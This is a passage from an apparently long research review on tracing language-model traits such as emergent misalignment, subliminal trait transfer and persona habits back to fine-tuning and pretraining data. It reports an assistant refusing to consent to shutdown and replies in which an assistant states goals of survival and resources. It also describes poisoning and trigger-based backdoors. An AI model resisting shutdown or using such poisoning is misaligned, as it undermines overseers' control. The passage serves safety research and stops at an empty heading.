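distance = 1 − cos(activation for the test prompt, average activation for the training prompts).

After fine-tuning, the prompts closest to the training data got the most harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Misalignment also fell by 52.5% on average when Li and colleagues kept the content but changed the format, rewriting advice as code or code as advice.

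Another experiment compared fine-tuned models with models that were instructed to be evil or saw eight evil replies in the prompt. If fine-tuning only installed an evil persona, all three groups should behave alike.

| Source of the harmful behaviour | Correlation with distance, average of four models | Correlation for OLMo alone | Average harm score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | −0.75 | −0.65 | 28 |
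| Instruction to be evil | −0.08 | −0.66 | 50 |
| Eight evil replies in the prompt | +0.43 | +0.77 | 17 |

The averages support the argument, but instructing OLMo to be evil produced the same pattern as fine-tuning. The correlations also use averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at the layer where the pattern was strongest, so distance predicts the answer to a single prompt less well than the correlations suggest.

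A more serious problem is that distance predicts where misbehaviour will appear but doesn't explain why the model misbehaves. Wang and colleagues used the same questions in their correct and incorrect datasets, so a test prompt is equally far from both by this measure. Only the incorrect answers made the model malicious. Something has to link wrong advice about cars to bank robbery, and a persona is still a reasonable candidate.

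Li and colleagues make a strong case against one universal evil persona. They compared the directions in activations that separated misaligned from normal behaviour after different kinds of training. The directions from medical and financial advice were similar (cosine similarity 0.77), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the OLMo model trained on medical advice raised its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%, while removing the medical-advice direction lowered it to 1.3%. These results are consistent with Marks and colleagues' account, in which the model has a distribution over characters, but fit poorly with the idea that it switches entirely to a single villain.

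### Old names for birds

Emergent misalignment begins with bad answers, but fine-tuning on answers that are merely old-fashioned can also change a model's persona. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned models to respond to requests such as "Name a bird species" with now-obsolete names from the naturalist John James Audubon. GPT-4.1 took on a broad nineteenth-century persona. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) notes that the effect was much weaker in an open-weight model and not significant in Qwen3-8B.

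In a later study, *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), a model with such a persona should talk about telegraphs and horse-drawn carriages as current and give a year in the 1800s as the present. The 81 test questions include what year it is, where a seriously ill person should go and how to tell that a storm is coming. The study also bars seven keywords from the data, including "Victorian" and "industrial revolution", to keep it from naming the period directly.

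Sorting training data by subject would put the old bird names under ornithology. But a speaker from the 1840s is more likely to use them than a modern one, so they are also evidence of when the speaker lived. The examples fit a narrower lesson equally well, which is to use old names for birds and change nothing else. They don't determine which lesson a model learns, and GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-8B evidently learned different ones.

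The result also complicates the two tests for facts and dispositions. GPT-4.1's answer to "What year is it?" changed because the speaker it was producing had changed, and the model presumably retained its knowledge of the twentieth century. But because the question looks like a test of knowledge, a researcher who saw only this answer might conclude that the bird names had taught the model a false fact about the date.

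### Preferences carried by numbers

Bird names still carry a clue that a person could notice. Cloud, Le and colleagues removed even that in *Subliminal Learning*, which appeared in 2025 and then in *Nature* in 2026. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely followed their procedure with open models:

1. A "teacher" model receives an instruction saying that it loves a certain animal, then continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
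2. The researchers discard every reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. They fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining lists without the instruction.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, using 50 differently worded questions and sampling 100 answers to each.

Qwen2.5-7B named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers before training, and in up to 50.4% after training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves. The figure reached 97.9% when the system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of each conversation) introduced the model as ChatGPT in both training and testing. The same procedure never worked for dolphins.

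#### Why a shared starting model matters

The effect is most reliable when teacher and student start from the same model. Cloud and colleagues gave a theoretical reason for this. Suppose both start from parameters θ₀, and the teacher acquired its trait through a small step Δ that lowers some loss L, so that Δ is proportional to −∇L(θ₀). The student now learns to match the teacher's outputs on inputs x. Let Jₓ be the matrix that shows how the outputs on x change with the parameters. To first order, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by JₓΔ. Under squared error, one training step therefore moves the student in the direction

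Δ_student = Σₓ JₓᵀJₓΔ.

The dot product of this direction with the teacher's step is

Δ · Δ_student = Σₓ ‖JₓΔ‖² ≥ 0.

To first order, the student's step therefore cannot raise L, and it lowers L whenever the trait affects the outputs for x. This holds even if x is unrelated to the trait. The argument fails if the student starts from a different model, because the same parameter changes need not have the same effect in another network.

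Suppose Marlin were a copy of the model being trained, fine-tuned to accept shutdown. A second copy trained to reproduce Marlin's ferry timetables would become slightly more inclined to accept shutdown, even though the timetables contain nothing about it. This matters in practice to developers who use one model to write training documents for its successor.

The theorem guarantees the direction of one tiny step but not its size, and it assumes that the student sees the teacher's full outputs instead of sampled numbers. Demonstrations usually need tens of thousands of examples. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) treats learning from these examples as a noisy inverse problem, in which the student must recover the teacher's shift from distorted evidence. The distortion comes from a matrix like ΣJₓᵀJₓ, which stretches some directions and shrinks others. Correcting for it recovers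 the teacher's direction much better. Influence functions multiply by an inverse Hessian for much the same reason.

#### What the student picks up

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the instruction to love an animal acts mostly as a steering vector, a fixed shift in the model's activations. Fine-tuning on the numbers gives the student a similar shift. When they removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. Replacing the corresponding part of the student's activations with the original model's reduced the preference by more than half.

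This account explains some of the failures. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the shift directly to the model did not change its favourite animal, and students did not learn these preferences from numbers either. The account also suggests why traits rarely pass between different models. OLMo's shifts made Qwen's number lists harder to predict, so training OLMo on those lists does not push it toward those shifts. Transfer between models is possible if the teacher answers a broad range of queries, according to work cited in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026).

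Subliminal learning may matter less for pretraining than its fame suggests. The open-model experiments used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA,

where B and A are thin matrices, r is the rank that limits how complex the correction can be, and α sets its size. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights, as pretraining does. Blank and colleagues likewise saw it only under low-rank training. It was fragile in other ways too. A Qwen model trained under the ChatGPT prompt and tested under its own default prompt named the wolf only about 1% of the time. On the other hand, Cloud and colleagues found strong and consistent transfer in GPT models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not disclose how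 that service trains them.

#### Random numbers without a teacher

The numbers need not come from a model with the trait. In a preliminary study, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) paired nearly 20,000 prompts asking for more numbers with uniform random numbers from 0 to 999. They trained a small Llama model on all of these, then used influence scores to estimate how much each number pushed the model towards answering "elephant" and away from other animals. They then trained a new copy of the model on the same lists, but left out of the loss the 27% of numbers whose scores were most strongly against "elephant".

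The share of "elephant" answers rose from 17% before training to 80% after. Leaving out the most pro-elephant numbers instead lowered the share to about zero, and leaving out numbers at random hardly changed it. Removing any tenth of the ranking shifted the answers roughly in line with that tenth's scores, so the effect did not depend on just a few numbers.

Attribution is most useful here, because the scores predicted how retraining would change a trait even when the text offered no clue. But the most effective numbers differed between models, and even between copies of one model trained with different random seeds, so nobody could compile a list of pro-elephant numbers that works across models.

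### Models that describe what they only practised

Training a model on behaviour can also change what it says about itself. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to make risky choices. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), such a model called itself "risk-seeking" when asked about its predisposition in choosing between two lotteries. In later work, researchers trained GPT-4o to make decisions using randomly chosen weights for the options' attributes. The model could then report those weights fairly accurately without seeing its own choices.

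A model's ability to describe its learned traits may partly have a simpler explanation than self-knowledge, although *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* argues that the model must have privileged access to its own internals. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) induced the ability with a single LoRA adapter of rank 1, the lowest possible, and reproduced nearly all of the fine-tuned behaviour with one steering vector. A single shift that favours risky options might also favour the word "risk-seeking", without the model inspecting its own internals. The vector's direction differed from task to task, which is evidence against a general faculty of self-observation.

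*Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes such reports as unreliable when models have not been trained specifically to give them. Even so, the reports weaken an inference that the two tests invite, that a model which correctly describes itself learned the description from documents that stated it. An assistant that correctly says it accepts being switched off could have learned to say so from conversations in which it only behaved that way, so there may be no document containing the statement for a researcher to find.

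### The limits of sorting by content

A document's effect on a model's character depends on its text, the model trained on it and the surrounding context. One list of bird names changed GPT-4.1 but had little effect on Qwen3-8B, and the same insecure code had different effects depending on who asked for it and why. A developer who sorts documents into factual and character-forming ones by their text alone therefore cannot label all these cases correctly.

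The effect of obviously harmful text also depends on the model and on how the text is presented. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that models give broadly similar judgments of which examples are harmful, but that the examples with the most influence on emergent misalignment differ across model families and sizes. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), the prompt contained eight pieces of bad financial or sports advice, and the models were not trained on them. When the advice appeared as an assistant's earlier replies, 32% to 34% of the scored answers to other questions were misaligned, compared with about 1% when the identical text appeared as documents. Training may work differently, but the result suggests that bad text is much less dangerous when it is presented as somebody else's document than when it is in the assistant's own voice.

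Sorting by content is still worth doing, because most of the surprising cases needed a dataset of nearly uniform examples, and a pretraining corpus is highly varied. How much protection this variety gives is unclear. Wang and colleagues found that correct examples could keep misalignment from showing, but their toxic persona feature was already more active when only 5% of the examples were bad and the behaviour test still detected no misalignment. *Homeopathic Learning* reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data can even strengthen its effect.

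The alternative is to test documents against the model itself. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) note that reading the data would miss a subliminal signal, but they found that gradients computed on such data correlate with the teacher's steering vector. That could help an auditor who already suspects a particular trait. But when Long and Paulo computed their scores on the model before it trained on the numbers, leaving out the anti-elephant ones raised the share of "elephant" answers only to between 25% and 28%. Leaving out numbers raised it to 80% when the scores came from a model that had already trained on the whole dataset, but a developer choosing pretraining documents would want to know their effect before training on them.

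## Tracing traits to fine-tuning examples

Attribution of traits is easiest to test in fine-tuning. The dataset may have only a few thousand examples, so researchers can score each one's influence on the trait, remove those with the highest scores, retrain the model and measure whether the trait has weakened. So far this has worked for narrow datasets built to produce a trait, but much less well for an assistant's general habits.

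### Why one reply is a poor target

The usual target function is the model's loss on one reply. If the prompt is x and the reply has tokens y₁ to yₘ, the gradient of this target is

∇f = −Σₜ ∇ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

Every token in a reply adds a term to the score, but few tokens express a trait. Suppose the assistant in the email scene answers, "I've archived the message about tonight's migration and moved the maintenance window to next month." Few of these words show resistance to being replaced, so a training example about archiving messages could get a high score even though it has nothing to do with shutdown.

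In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on extreme opinions and asked it about taking revenge. The model recommended a black-market weapon and also mentioned identity verification, privacy and free-speech law. They then used the features of a sparse autoencoder to group the training examples by topic. Ordinary influence functions ranked the groups about legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences as most influential.

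This weakness matters most when two examples share a subject but teach opposite conduct. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested for it in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark that scores the same methods on facts and on toxic content. For toxicity, they hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations and used other unsafe examples as queries. In a harder version, they added conversations in which the assistant refuses a toxic request. For facts, they replaced names in the supporting passages with related but wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft, to make word matching less useful.

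The table gives their results for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The fact score is the share of relevant passages that a method placed in its top 50. The toxicity score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if all the unsafe examples rank above all the others.

| Method | Facts | Toxicity, no refusals added | Toxicity, refusals added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 0.236 | Not tested | Not tested |
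| Similarity of activations | 0.552 | 0.759 | 0.597 |
| Gradient similarity (cosine) | 0.584 | 0.686 | 0.510 |
| EK-FAC | 0.485 | 0.609 | 0.334 |
| WildGuard, a classifier for harmful text | Not tested | 0.827 | 0.817 |

Gradient methods traced facts better than keyword search once the names no longer matched. On toxicity, they often gave high scores to refusals, while WildGuard's score hardly changed. The largest drop was in an 8-billion-parameter model, where activation similarity fell from 0.989 to 0.585.

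Stories in which an AI accepts shutdown are related to stories in which it resists in the same way that these refusals are related to the unsafe replies. A researcher who used the loss on one resisting reply as the target could expect both kinds of story to rank near the top. The benchmark scores still have some causal value, since removing the 30 examples that one gradient method ranked highest made the retrained model safer.

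### From a reply to a direction

Kowal and colleagues replace the reply with a persona vector. To find such a vector, researchers collect replies that show a trait and replies that do not, average the model's activations over each set, and subtract one average from the other. If both sets answer similar questions, much of the topic and wording cancels out. The remaining direction, v, represents the trait at one layer of the network. If a(x) is the activation at that layer for a test input x, the strength of the trait is

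c(x) = v · a(x).

Concept Influence puts the gradient of c(x) where the gradient of the reply's loss used to be:

score(z) = −∇c(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

With the minus sign, a positive score again marks an example that supports the trait, because a loss falls as the model learns, whereas c rises. The score still depends on the test input, because it estimates how the training example z would change the trait's activation on that input.

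This calculation is as slow as an ordinary influence function, so Kowal and colleagues simplify it. The chain rule splits each gradient into two parts:

∇c(x) = J(x)ᵀ v and ∇L(z) = J(z)ᵀ g(z).

Here J holds the derivatives of the activation with respect to the parameters, and g(z) is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activation. Parameters in later layers cannot affect the activation, so they play no part. Ignoring curvature, by setting H to the identity matrix, gives

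score(z) ≈ −vᵀ J(x) J(z)ᵀ g(z).

The product J(x)J(z)ᵀ describes how far an update learned from the training example carries over to the test input. Kowal and colleagues replace this product with the identity matrix too, which leaves

score(z) ≈ −v · g(z).

The formula no longer includes the test input, so the approximation in effect assumes that what the model learns from one example carries over fully to every other situation. That is a strong assumption for emergent misalignment, where the puzzle is why training on advice about cars should affect answers about money.

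The next step gets rid of gradients altogether. Training moves the activation along −g(z), the direction that makes the training reply more probable. A rough substitute for this direction is the difference between the activation for the training reply y and the activation for the reply y′ that the model would have written itself. If q is the prompt in the training example, the score becomes

projection difference = v · [a(q, y) − a(q, y′)].

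Runjin Chen and colleagues had already used this formula in 2025, in their work on persona vectors, to find fine-tuning data that would produce a trait. The link to influence functions is loose, because nothing guarantees that the difference and the gradient point the same way. Still, the derivation makes clear which assumptions the shortcut needs. Leaving out the model's own reply gives the simplest version:

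vector filter = v · a(q, y).

The vector filter scores each training reply without subtracting the score of the model's own reply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one training reply scores 5 along the direction for accepting shutdown, and the model's own reply to the same prompt also scores 5. A second training reply scores 3, and the model's own reply to that prompt scores 0. The vector filter ranks the first training reply higher. Subtracting the model's own scores gives projection differences of 0 and 3, which rank the second higher. This order is more useful because the model already behaves as the first reply would teach it to.

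Kowal and colleagues timed the methods on 1,000 training examples:

| Method | What the score uses | Time | Speed relative to influence functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Gradients, curvature, a test reply | 1,161 s | 1× |
| Concept Influence | Gradients, curvature, a trait direction | 1,170 s | 1× |
| Projection difference | Activations for the training reply and the model's own reply | 142 s | 8.2× |
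| Vector filter | Activations for the training reply | 57 s | 20.4× |

The times for the two gradient methods exclude curvature estimation, so the real gap is wider. The vector filter also works on the original model, so a developer can use it before fine-tuning.

### Filtering and retraining

To test the rankings, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, and school math with mistakes. Half the examples in each dataset were harmless. They scored every example, removed those with the highest or the lowest scores, and retrained. Another language model then rated the retrained models for "evil" and for sycophancy from 0 to 100.

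Removing the top-ranked examples generally lowered the trait substantially. Training on only the top 10–20% sometimes produced a much more evil model than training on the full dataset. With insecure code, Qwen's evil score was about 1 after training on the full dataset and about ten times higher after training on a selected subset. Concept Influence separated harmful from harmless data better than ordinary influence functions did for every dataset and trait.

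It also found more plausible topics behind the reply about revenge. The most influential groups concerned slavery and oppression, conspiracy theories, apocalyptic themes and crime, and almost all of their influence came from the harmful half of the data. Kowal and colleagues report that the top group scored nearly 2,000 times higher than the top group under influence functions, but that ratio means little because the two scores measure changes in different quantities.

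The fast methods did well when the training data resembled the test questions, as with opinions and medical advice. On the mathematics data they became unreliable, and the vector filter sometimes failed completely to identify the harmful examples. We would expect this from the derivation. A wrong sum contains little that can be detected with a direction for evil, so it must affect the model's character through how training on it generalizes, and the fast methods leave out that term. The gradient methods include it and remained more reliable.

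The model's behavior before fine-tuning also mattered. Qwen was already slightly sycophantic, scoring about 5, and projection difference was the best method for that trait on the opinions and medical data. Kowal and colleagues suggest that subtracting the model's own reply helped separate examples that would increase sycophancy from those that only matched its existing level.

They also tested the methods on real data, the OpenAssistant collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which 2–3% are toxic. Fine-tuning a Qwen2 base model on all the English conversations raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. When fine-tuned on only the 5% of examples that the vector filter rated safest, the model also scored 67 for following instructions, with an evil score of 0.8. The evil scale runs to 100, so even the unfiltered model scored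 low.

A direction can also represent a trait that nobody has named yet. In a small test, Kowal and colleagues trained a 33-million-parameter model for children's stories to produce hateful text whenever a trigger phrase appeared. As targets, they used internal features that existed only after this training. The resulting scores identified the responsible examples with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.946, where 1 is perfect, even though the procedure used no information about the trigger. An auditor who suspects that a model has changed but does not know how would need a method like this.

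### Ranking examples that are all bad

An attribution method can do well on a dataset that is half harmless just by separating good answers from bad ones. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (September 2026), Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues ruled this out by training only on bad advice. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 on 5,900 examples of wrong advice about careers, and repeated the experiment with advice about cars and education.

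They also dealt with the problem of wording in a different way, without a persona vector. The misaligned model wrote ten replies to each of 44 test questions, and another language model gave every reply a score s from 0 (misaligned) to 9 (aligned). The target's gradient is then a weighted sum,

∇f = Σ (s − s̄) ∇ log p(reply | question),

where s̄ is the average score for that question. Replies that are better than average and replies that are worse than average get opposite signs. If two replies to a question about quick money both open with the same sentence, and score 8 and 2, their weights are 3 and −3, and the terms for the shared sentence cancel exactly. What remains depends on how the good and bad replies differ. This resembles the paired answers that Sindlinger and colleagues used for grammar and facts, except that the model writes the answers and a judge decides how far apart they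 are.

Paulo and colleagues then removed a fifth of the career advice in several ways and retrained the model 12 times for each, with different random seeds and data orders.

| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random examples | Almost unchanged |
| Most influential, by influence score | About 40% |
| Least influential, by influence score | Almost 55% |
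| Most harmful, by WildGuard | No significant change |
| Least harmful, by WildGuard | About 47% |

The same amount of bad advice can have a large effect or almost none, depending on the examples, and the influence scores indicate which ones matter. The scores were informative in the middle of the ranking too. When the researchers trained separate models on each tenth of the ranked data, misalignment mostly rose with the scores, from 20 points below that of a model trained on a random tenth to 20 points above it.

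Models trained on the least influential 5% of examples still gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, compared with up to 60% for the most influential 5%. But when mixed with worse advice, the low-scoring examples seem to have diluted its effect, which would explain why removing them raised the rate of misaligned answers. Part of the difference may also come from how well the models learned the narrow task, since a model that learns less of everything will also be less misaligned. After training on the least influential fifth, the share of bad answers within the training subject fell from about 95% to just under 80%.

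WildGuard was at a disadvantage here because it classed all the examples as unsafe and could rank them only by its confidence. In a further test, where half of the advice was good, WildGuard separated good from bad almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.9998, against 0.9171 for EK-FAC. Yet removing the fifth of the examples that EK-FAC ranked highest reduced misalignment slightly more than removing WildGuard's top fifth. Finding bad examples is evidently a different task from finding the ones that change the model most. The toxicity scores in Jiao and colleagues' benchmark mainly measure how well a method does the first task, so they are limited evidence of how well it does the second.

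#### What makes an example influential

The most influential examples may be those whose bad advice is harder to attribute to carelessness. One tells a jobseeker to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. Another advises a landscaper who wants to become an interior designer to skip all courses and watch home renovation shows for six months. In one of the least influential examples, a software engineer with 14 years' experience asks for advanced training and gets a link to a beginners' course. This is poor advice, but a careless person could give it in good faith.

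Paulo and colleagues say they have found no convincing explanation for why some training examples matter more than others. One possibility is that more absurd or reckless advice gives the model more evidence about the speaker's character. The researchers tested ideas of this kind by having a language model rate every example for wrongness, potential harm, the user's vulnerability, subtlety and confidence. Wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence, but choosing training data by these ratings changed misalignment less than choosing it by influence scores.

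Any such account would also have to explain why scores differ between models. For car advice, the scores from most pairs of models had rank correlations between 0.3 and 0.6. For careers and education, some of the correlations were negative. Two runs of the same model with different seeds had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, so noise is not the main reason for the differences. Filtering with another model's scores still helped, but usually less than filtering with the model's own scores. Scores were not clearly more similar between models from the same family. A developer therefore can't compute a list of dangerous examples on a small model and rely on it for a larger one.

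The agreement between seeds is encouraging. In their arithmetic study, Lee and colleagues trained models from scratch, and the corresponding correlations never exceeded 0.09. Fine-tuning runs start from the same trained model, which probably determines much of what makes an example influential.

### Habits that filtering did not remove

The misalignment caused by unusual data such as bad advice clearly comes from the dataset, but an assistant's ordinary habits may have no such source. Rosser and Lee (2026), in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tried to remove seven of these habits from OLMo 3, including using bold formatting, presenting both sides of an argument, leaning liberal, telling users their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests.

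They first tested their methods on a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations. They used each method to select half of the data for removal.

| How the removed half was chosen | Share of the bad advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0% | 18.7% |
| At random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Shift in activations during fine-tuning | 68% | 6.1% |
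| Probe, which works much like the vector filter | 76% | 2.7% |
| A language model reading each example | 97% | 0% |

EK-FAC did little better than chance here. It removed slightly more bad advice than the method based on activation shifts but left twice as much misalignment, so the examples it missed must have been more harmful. By contrast, Paulo and colleagues found that EK-FAC chose the more consequential examples. The two experiments used different data and built their targets differently, and neither isolates the cause. Having a model read the examples looks like the better choice, at least when half the data is obviously bad.

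Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a midtrained OLMo 3 on about 25,000 conversations, scored each conversation for each of the assistant's habits, and removed the top 10% or 25%. For most habits, no scoring method was reliably better than removing conversations at random. Only about 0.2% of the conversations contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", yet the model produced such phrases just as often after the top 10% were removed. Deleting the asterisks that mark bold text in the training data did not reduce the model's use of bold either.

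Unlike the other habits, refusal became less common after filtering, and a model trained only on coding problems did not acquire it. When Rosser and Lee mixed in the conversations that their methods had linked to refusal, the model began to refuse. The other habits appeared even when the model was trained only on code or scientific reasoning, although it used less bold text and comforted users less.

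Rosser and Lee suggest that most of these habits already belonged to an assistant character in the midtrained model, and that almost any example of an assistant at work brings out the whole character. If so, no particular fine-tuning example taught the model to say that feelings are valid. Filtering worked somewhat better, especially for the habit of comforting users, when they started from a checkpoint before midtraining. This supports their explanation, because midtraining includes a lot of assistant-like text.

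This is close to what persona selection predicts, and it would mean that many dispositions come from outside the fine-tuning data, so attribution within that data would miss their source. The evidence is preliminary, because the model trained on only 1% of the usual data, with a low-rank adapter, and gave usable answers as an assistant only about half the time. In such a weak model, a habit can seem to fade because the model has stopped acting as an assistant. In one case, filtering appeared to have removed the model's references to ethical theories, but the retrained model had barely learned to be an assistant.

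### Why the opposing examples lost

Even when a ranking is accurate, it may not explain a trait. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a 2026 study of OLMo 3, gives an example. After preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies, OLMo began to affirm the beliefs of a user who seemed psychotic. The pair with the highest attribution score favoured compliance over refusal, while the pair with the lowest score favoured refusal. The study objects that the top pair does not explain the change, because every behaviour has top-ranked and bottom-ranked examples, and the ranking does not show why those at the top outweighed those at the bottom.

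An account of a trait has to cover the whole dataset, because the strongest examples in each direction can mislead. Suppose that 400 examples each push a model towards refusal with a strength of 2, and 600 each push it towards compliance with a strength of 1.5. The strongest single examples favour refusal, but the totals are 800 for refusal and 900 for compliance, so the model becomes more compliant.

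The study therefore tries to predict changes in values from a dataset before training on it. It measures values with 43,960 questions, each of which forces a choice between two of 265 values, such as playfulness and sensitivity to mental health. A language model judges how strongly each answer favours either value. Every value i then gets a score sᵢ, chosen so that the probability that i prevails over j fits

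p(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ)).

OLMo's values shifted most during fine-tuning on example conversations and preference training. They shifted less during an earlier round of fine-tuning on reasoning, and least during reinforcement learning, perhaps because the rewards covered only tasks with checkable answers. The example conversations made the model safer, but preference training then undid part of this, presumably unintentionally.

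To predict such shifts, the researchers gave each value its own direction in the model's activations. For preference data, the predicted change in value i is the average, over all pairs, of

vᵢ · [a(preferred reply) − a(rejected reply)].

When the training data are conversations with no rejected reply, the method uses the model's own reply instead, as projection difference does. The predicted order of the changes correlated positively with the actual order for most models and datasets. A simpler method, which compares text embeddings that represent only what the text says, predicted the order better for ordinary conversations. But it failed for buggy code, where the requests look harmless, while activations still gave a moderate correlation.

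Using only 1% of a dataset gave similar predictions, which suggests that the values were spread throughout the data. This is consistent with Rosser and Lee's experiments, in which filtering failed. If each 1% of a dataset reflects about the same values, removing 10% should change little.

The method can get even the direction of a change wrong. In one preference dataset, the preferred replies were safer than the rejected ones but less safe than what OLMo would have written. The method predicted that training on this dataset would make the model safer, but the model became less safe. The researchers call their overall results somewhat inconclusive and suspect that their approximations are too simple. Many of the 265 values also move together with a general readiness to refuse. The researchers wrote new questions that avoid refusals, but the values still tended to move together, so the method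 may mostly predict whether a model becomes more cautious, rather than which of its more specific values change.

### Rewriting examples instead of removing them

If many examples teach the same lesson, the remaining ones will make up for any that a developer removes. Changing what an example teaches is therefore a stronger test of whether attribution has found useful examples to intervene on. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues used four models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters to compare removing examples with changing them. They mainly targeted abstention, which means declining to answer questions that have no known answer or start from a false premise.

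The researchers used EK-FAC to find the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples that most supported abstention and the 2.5% that most opposed it. In one opposing example, a user asks whether two obscure pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the assistant compares them confidently. They deleted such examples, doubled their weight, or kept the questions and replaced the answers. The new answers either admitted ignorance or encouraged the model to answer anyway.

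Deleting or reweighting examples had weak, unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, even though influence scores are supposed to predict the effects of these changes. Rewriting the same examples moved abstention in the intended direction in all four models, more than rewriting random examples did. The gains were largest for the two kinds of unanswerable question in the target, so the models had not simply begun to refuse everything.

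Selecting examples by their position along an internal direction for unanswerable questions worked about as well when the new answers discouraged abstention, but much less well when they encouraged it, probably because many of the selected examples already contained an admission of ignorance. The vector filter has the same weakness because it favours examples that display the trait most clearly, and the model may have the least left to learn from these.

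Luo and colleagues repeated the comparison for refusals of harmful requests in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The table gives scores on two of their safety benchmarks, where a higher score means a safer model.

| Change to the data | WildJailbreak | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.792 | 0.841 |
| Delete examples that oppose refusal | 0.784 | 0.825 |
| Double the weight of examples that support refusal | 0.779 | 0.816 |
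| Rewrite supporting examples to refuse | 0.880 | 0.859 |
| Rewrite random examples to refuse | 0.795 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite supporting examples to comply | 0.334 | 0.416 |
| Rewrite random examples to comply | 0.346 | 0.631 |

Neither deletion nor extra weight made the model safer, though both should have. Rewriting influential examples as refusals improved safety on WildJailbreak, while rewriting random examples the same way had almost no effect there. The choice of examples mattered less consistently when they were rewritten to comply. Rewriting a random 2.5% of the data this way reduced safety on WildJailbreak nearly as much as rewriting the influential examples, but not on HarmBench.

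When the influential examples taught refusal, the model became safer but also did worse on XSTest, which checks whether a model still answers harmless questions that sound dangerous. Its score fell from 0.516 to 0.252. Luo and colleagues attribute the drop to a target that combined many kinds of refusal. They also note that their method suits behaviours with a clear opposite, for which someone can write both versions of an answer. Accepting shutdown is one example. A trait like warmth is harder because reversing it would mean rewording the whole reply.

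## Tracing persona, tone and values to pretraining documents

Rosser and Lee found that an assistant's habits persist when the fine-tuning examples that display them are removed, so the habits probably come from pretraining documents. Only a few studies have looked for their source there.

### An assistant that refuses to be shut down

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues studied a conversation in which a user tells an early AI research assistant at Anthropic that an experiment is over and asks for its consent to be shut down. The assistant refuses, saying that it enjoys living and learning. The researchers scanned at least 10 million passages of pretraining text for those that most influenced this reply, and did the same for two replies in which the assistant played a misaligned AI.

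| The assistant's reply | A top passage for the 810-million-parameter model | A top passage for the 52-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to consent to a shutdown | A history of Anglican churches in the American colonies | A science-fiction scene with the computer Hal and a departing crew |
| Plans to make paperclips until resources run out | The word "paper", repeated over and over | An article on an AI that might hide its abilities to protect itself |
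| Says it wants superintelligence, resources and survival | Garbled advice about Minecraft servers | An article on why a robot sent for coffee would disable its off switch |

In the smaller model, the top 20 passages for the shutdown reply all shared short runs of words with it but little else. The Minecraft passage says that players must gather resources, survive and defend themselves, which closely matches the wording of the assistant's stated goals. In the larger model, the passages behind the shutdown reply were mostly science fiction in which an AI behaves like a living thing and often wants to keep existing. The passages behind the other two replies were almost entirely articles about catastrophic risks from AI.

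Some of the passages about survival contain no AI. In one, a man dying of thirst in the desert watches a snake and decides to face his end bravely. In another, the brain, stomach and bowels of a chronically ill person argue during a bad day. Even the scene with Hal is an ambiguous example of resistance. Hal is lonely and wants the crew to stay, and a crew member keeps a hand near the cut-off switch, but Hal never openly refuses an order in the part that Grosse and colleagues print. A filter for stories about AIs that resist shutdown could easily miss all three.

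The scores were small. A score of 1 means that one more copy of the passage in the training data would multiply the probability of the whole reply by e, or about 2.7. The coffee-robot article scored 0.088, so one more copy would multiply the probability by 1.09. The page that repeats "paper" has the highest score in the table, 0.910, so a high score does not guarantee a meaningful connection.

### Imitation, description and planning

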